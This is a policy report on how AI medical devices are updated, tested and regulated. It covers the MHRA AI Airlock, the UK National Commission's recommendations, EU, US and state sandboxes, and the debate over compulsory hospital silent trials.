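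NHS England wrote a plan for managing changes to Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts summaries when patients leave hospital. The plan covers changes to the prompts, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring. Each kind of change has its own trigger, required evidence and human sign-off. The team uses the same measures, such as how often the tool invents or omits facts, to monitor the current version and to decide whether a new one may replace it. If the new version misses a threshold, the current one stays in use.

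A plan for the sepsis alert might let the supplier retrain the model on data from recent patients, keeping the same inputs, or move the alert threshold within a set range. It would not cover using the alert on children or having it order antibiotics. The supplier would also have to compare each new version with the one the assessor originally approved, because if the plan allowed each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%.

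The technical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A workshop on DeepX AI, which helps sort skin lesions that may be cancer, considered whether a plan could let doctors gradually stop confirming its results. This might require no change to the model, but it would remove a safeguard that assessors had relied on when they approved the product.

The legal basis for these plans varies by country. In the US, Congress explicitly authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept them in 2022, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The IMDRF, an international group of device regulators, has since finalised principles for countries that want to write their own rules. Britain published draft regulations in 2026 that would require an assessor known as an Approved Body to approve a plan before the manufacturer uses it, according to Latham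 & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*.

The British draft leaves out products in the lowest risk class, Class I, such as TORTUS, a self-registered note-writing tool. MHRA advisers pointed out that nobody verifies a Class I product's stated purpose when it enters the market. A hospital that uses such a product can't assume an outside assessor has looked at either the original version or the latest update.

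### What the AI Airlock tests

The MHRA started the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where its rules are a poor fit for AI products. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to spring 2026. It had 51 applicants, most of them small companies, and accepted seven products.

| Product | Purpose | Main question | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts clinical notes | When does a note-writer begin to influence diagnosis? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
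| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How can the NHS monitor and update it? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses images of bowel tissue | Which measures of performance are fair? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
| Nu and Aegis | Coach and monitor people on a weight-loss programme | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Workshop only |
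| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye diseases | How can its makers monitor it with so few patients? | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Helps sort skin lesions that may be cancer | Does it work equally well on all skin tones? | Workshop only |
| Octopath | Looks for cancer in images of tissue | How should its makers evaluate and retrain it? | Workshop only |

The names of the three test environments can mislead. In the "simulation" environment, experts discuss imagined situations rather than simulating a ward. The "virtual" environment is a controlled setting where the developer runs the product on prepared data. In the "real-world" environment, the developer runs the product in its intended setting but separately from patient care, using past or synthetic data. This is closer to a replay or a silent trial than to ordinary use. Four of the seven products went through only a workshop, so the programme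 produced no new measurements of how well those four work.

The MHRA still learned from the workshops how participants interpreted a product's intended purpose under its rules. At first, they relied partly on disclaimers and the wording of the company's claims. After seeing concrete examples, they relied much more on what the product did and who used it. A company therefore can't keep a chatbot outside medical device law just by calling it a wellness coach. However, the experts could not agree on when a language model's answer counts as a diagnosis. Telling users that they appear to have iron deficiency anaemia sounds like a diagnosis, while telling them that their haemoglobin is low may not, although either answer could lead them to see a doctor.

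The three products that went beyond a workshop gave the MHRA firmer evidence. In the TORTUS case, a safeguard did well in staged tests but made no measurable difference in ordinary consultations. The makers of PANProfiler compared two versions and found that the newer one performed better, with the same purpose and risk class. They concluded that current rules could in principle cover the update but are unclear about whether it needs a new assessment. Without clear guidance, some companies may delay improvements and others may release changes that needed more scrutiny.

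The research agency Woodnewton independently evaluated phase 2. Participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran it and valued talking openly with the regulator. They also found the timetable short, and technical experts recommended 6 to 12 months of testing instead of about five. Their most consistent complaint was that the programme had not yet led to clear guidance for everyone else. Woodnewton studied how well the programme worked for those involved, so its results do not show whether the Airlock makes products safer for patients.

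The government has funded a third phase for three years, at a cost of £3.6 million according to the MHRA. It concentrates on monitoring products after release. On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the NHS, also launched a separate Airlock for mental health. *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. Only chatbots with a medical purpose come under device law, so many people may be relying on products that no medical regulator has examined.

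### Forty-four recommendations

The Airlock's findings fed into a larger review, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025 and two doctors chaired. In the Commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The 761 responses came from people who chose to take part, so they do not represent the public or the health service as a whole.

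The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), its central conclusion was that regulation should be proportionate to risk, continue throughout a product's life and involve the whole health system. This is close to the argument that safety depends on more than the model. The MHRA also reported that the Commission wanted the agency to have stronger enforcement powers to use when a product falls short.

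The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the first deadlines:

- The MHRA will publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026.
- It will consult in 2027 on which products count as medical devices and how to classify them.
- A full timetable for all 44 recommendations will follow by spring 2027.

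Ministers also promised to explore staged authorisation, in which the NHS could use a promising product early under close supervision while researchers collect more evidence. This resembles the supervised pilot in the sequence of tests. Patients could get a useful tool sooner, but the safeguards would depend on details the government has not settled, such as who may stop the pilot and after how many injuries. Accepting a recommendation does not change the law, so hospitals and manufacturers still work under regulations from 2002 that lawmakers wrote mainly for devices that stay the same.

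### How the EU and the US compare

The EU's AI Act has two routes for testing a product under supervision. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. National authorities now have until 2 August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*, which also lists new dates for the rules on high-risk AI. Those rules will apply to uses such as law enforcement from 2 December 2027, and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

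Companies can choose whether to join a sandbox. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. The company still has to pay for any damage it causes to others. At the end, the authority writes an exit report that the company can use to help show it complies with the law. The public can read this report only if both the company and the authority agree.

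The second route is testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The 2024 text covers listed high-risk uses such as policing and recruitment, while medical devices have their own rules on clinical studies. The company needs approval for its test plan, and the test may last six months and can be extended once for another six. People must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not negatively affect the people involved. A facial recognition trial in which officers stop passers-by would be unlikely to meet that condition, but a silent trial with volunteers on the watchlist might meet it.

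In the US, a company usually needs the FDA's permission before it sells a medical device. For most AI devices, it has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often does not require a clinical trial. This helps explain why so few authorised AI devices have a registered prospective trial. The FDA publishes a list of AI devices and summaries of its decisions, but a hospital may find no evidence there about patients like its own. In December 2025, the agency announced TEMPO, a pilot in which selected makers of digital health devices can supply their devices to patients and collect data while the FDA does not enforce some requirements.

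Some US states have sandboxes that relax their own laws. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without penalties under the laws the state has waived. Utah has offered agreements since 2024 that can reduce fines and give a company time to correct violations. In January 2026, it announced one with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions without a doctor. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 correct renewals in a row would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%, which may be too high for a drug with dangerous interactions.

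| Programme | What is mandatory | Protection for participants | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Airlock | Nothing, since joining is voluntary, but device law still applies | Advice from the regulator | A programme report, workshop reports and the companies' own case studies |
| EU sandboxes | Countries must provide them by August 2027, but companies need not join | No AI Act fines for those who follow the plan in good faith | Annual reports, and exit reports if both sides agree |
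| EU real-world testing | An approved plan and, normally, informed consent | None from claims for damage | A register entry, except for police tests |
| US FDA | Permission before sale for most devices | Freedom to make updates covered by an approved change control plan | A list of AI devices and summaries of decisions |
| Texas sandbox | Quarterly reports from companies that join | No state penalties under waived laws | An annual report to the legislature |
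| Utah agreements | Whatever the agreement requires | Lower fines and time to correct violations | An annual report to a legislative committee |

None of these programmes requires every hospital to run a silent trial before using an AI product. In the EU, Britain and the US, a manufacturer can have permission to sell a product to a hospital that has never tested it.

### Should silent trials be compulsory?

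Melissa McCradden proposes that every hospital should have to run a silent trial before it adopts an AI tool. The best evidence for this proposal is that models can do worse on live cases, as Toronto's kidney model and all 12 of Stanford's laboratory models did. Hospitals have little commercial reason to publish a failure, and vendors have less, so if trials are voluntary, the next hospital may discover the same fault by using the tool on its patients.

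Cost is the most common objection. The computing is cheap, but a small hospital may lack the engineers and data scientists that Stanford already had. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would also take about two years to reach the 6,150 patients that the invented hospital needs to measure sensitivity. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam, identifies institutions' ability to adopt, monitor and learn from AI as the next problem for policy. A legal duty would not create that ability, and small hospitals might respond by avoiding AI altogether or by running a trial too small to find anything.

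Delaying release can also harm patients. In Sweden's MASAI trial, screening with AI support found about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women than standard screening. A region that postponed AI support for a year would find many of those cancers later. The harm from this is uncertain because the trial did not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a tool works at a particular hospital, *D* the months a silent trial would delay it, and *L* the months a harmful tool would run before anyone noticed. Assume that a good tool does as much good each month as a bad one does harm, and that the trial catches every bad tool. The trial is then worth the delay if:

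(1 − q) × L > q × D

If the trial takes three months and a bad tool would go unnoticed for two years, the trial is worthwhile unless the hospital is at least 89% sure the tool works. If good monitoring would expose a bad tool within three months, the hospital needs to be only 50% sure to skip the trial. Nobody has measured *q* across a representative group of hospitals. The published review of silent trials can't be used to estimate it, because hospitals choose which tools to test and researchers choose which results to publish.

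A shorter compulsory test would avoid much of the cost. A hospital needs far fewer patients to learn how many alerts its nurses would face than to measure sensitivity, because every patient counts towards the alert rate, not just those with sepsis. If a model flags 20% of patients, 500 patients are enough to estimate that share within 3.5 percentage points, although only about 20 of them would have sepsis. The hospital could use the same 500 to check whether any data fail to arrive. Replaying a few old scans, as Toronto could have done, takes an afternoon. Larger hospitals could then pool their evidence on sensitivity, and small ones could use the results from places with similar patients. The evidence for requiring this shorter test is much stronger than the evidence for requiring a full accuracy trial at every site.

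### Do regulatory sandboxes lower the standard?

Critics of regulatory sandboxes fear that governments use them to excuse companies from rules that protect the public. This fairly describes some programmes but not others. Texas waives laws, the EU suspends fines under one law but leaves companies liable for damage, and the AI Airlock mainly offers advice. The effect on safety depends on which rule a government relaxes and what it requires in return. There is little evidence on whether any of these programmes increased or reduced harm to the people in them.

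A second fear is that companies will present their place in a sandbox as a sign of quality. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that companies in the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital after joining than similar companies that had not yet joined. Investors may have learned something useful from the regulator's choice, or they may have mistaken admission for approval. The study did not measure the quality or safety of the products.

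The AI Airlock tries to prevent this mistake. Healthcare Management's *MHRA trials five AI technologies* notes that selection is not regulatory approval. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, the companies pay for their own studies. They also wrote the detailed case studies. Both give them some control over what is measured and how the results are presented. Yet the programme published the unflattering finding that drift remained in one in five of TORTUS's real notes. A hospital can use that figure to decide how carefully its doctors must read the drafts. It would learn much less from an EU sandbox if the company had chosen to keep its exit report private.
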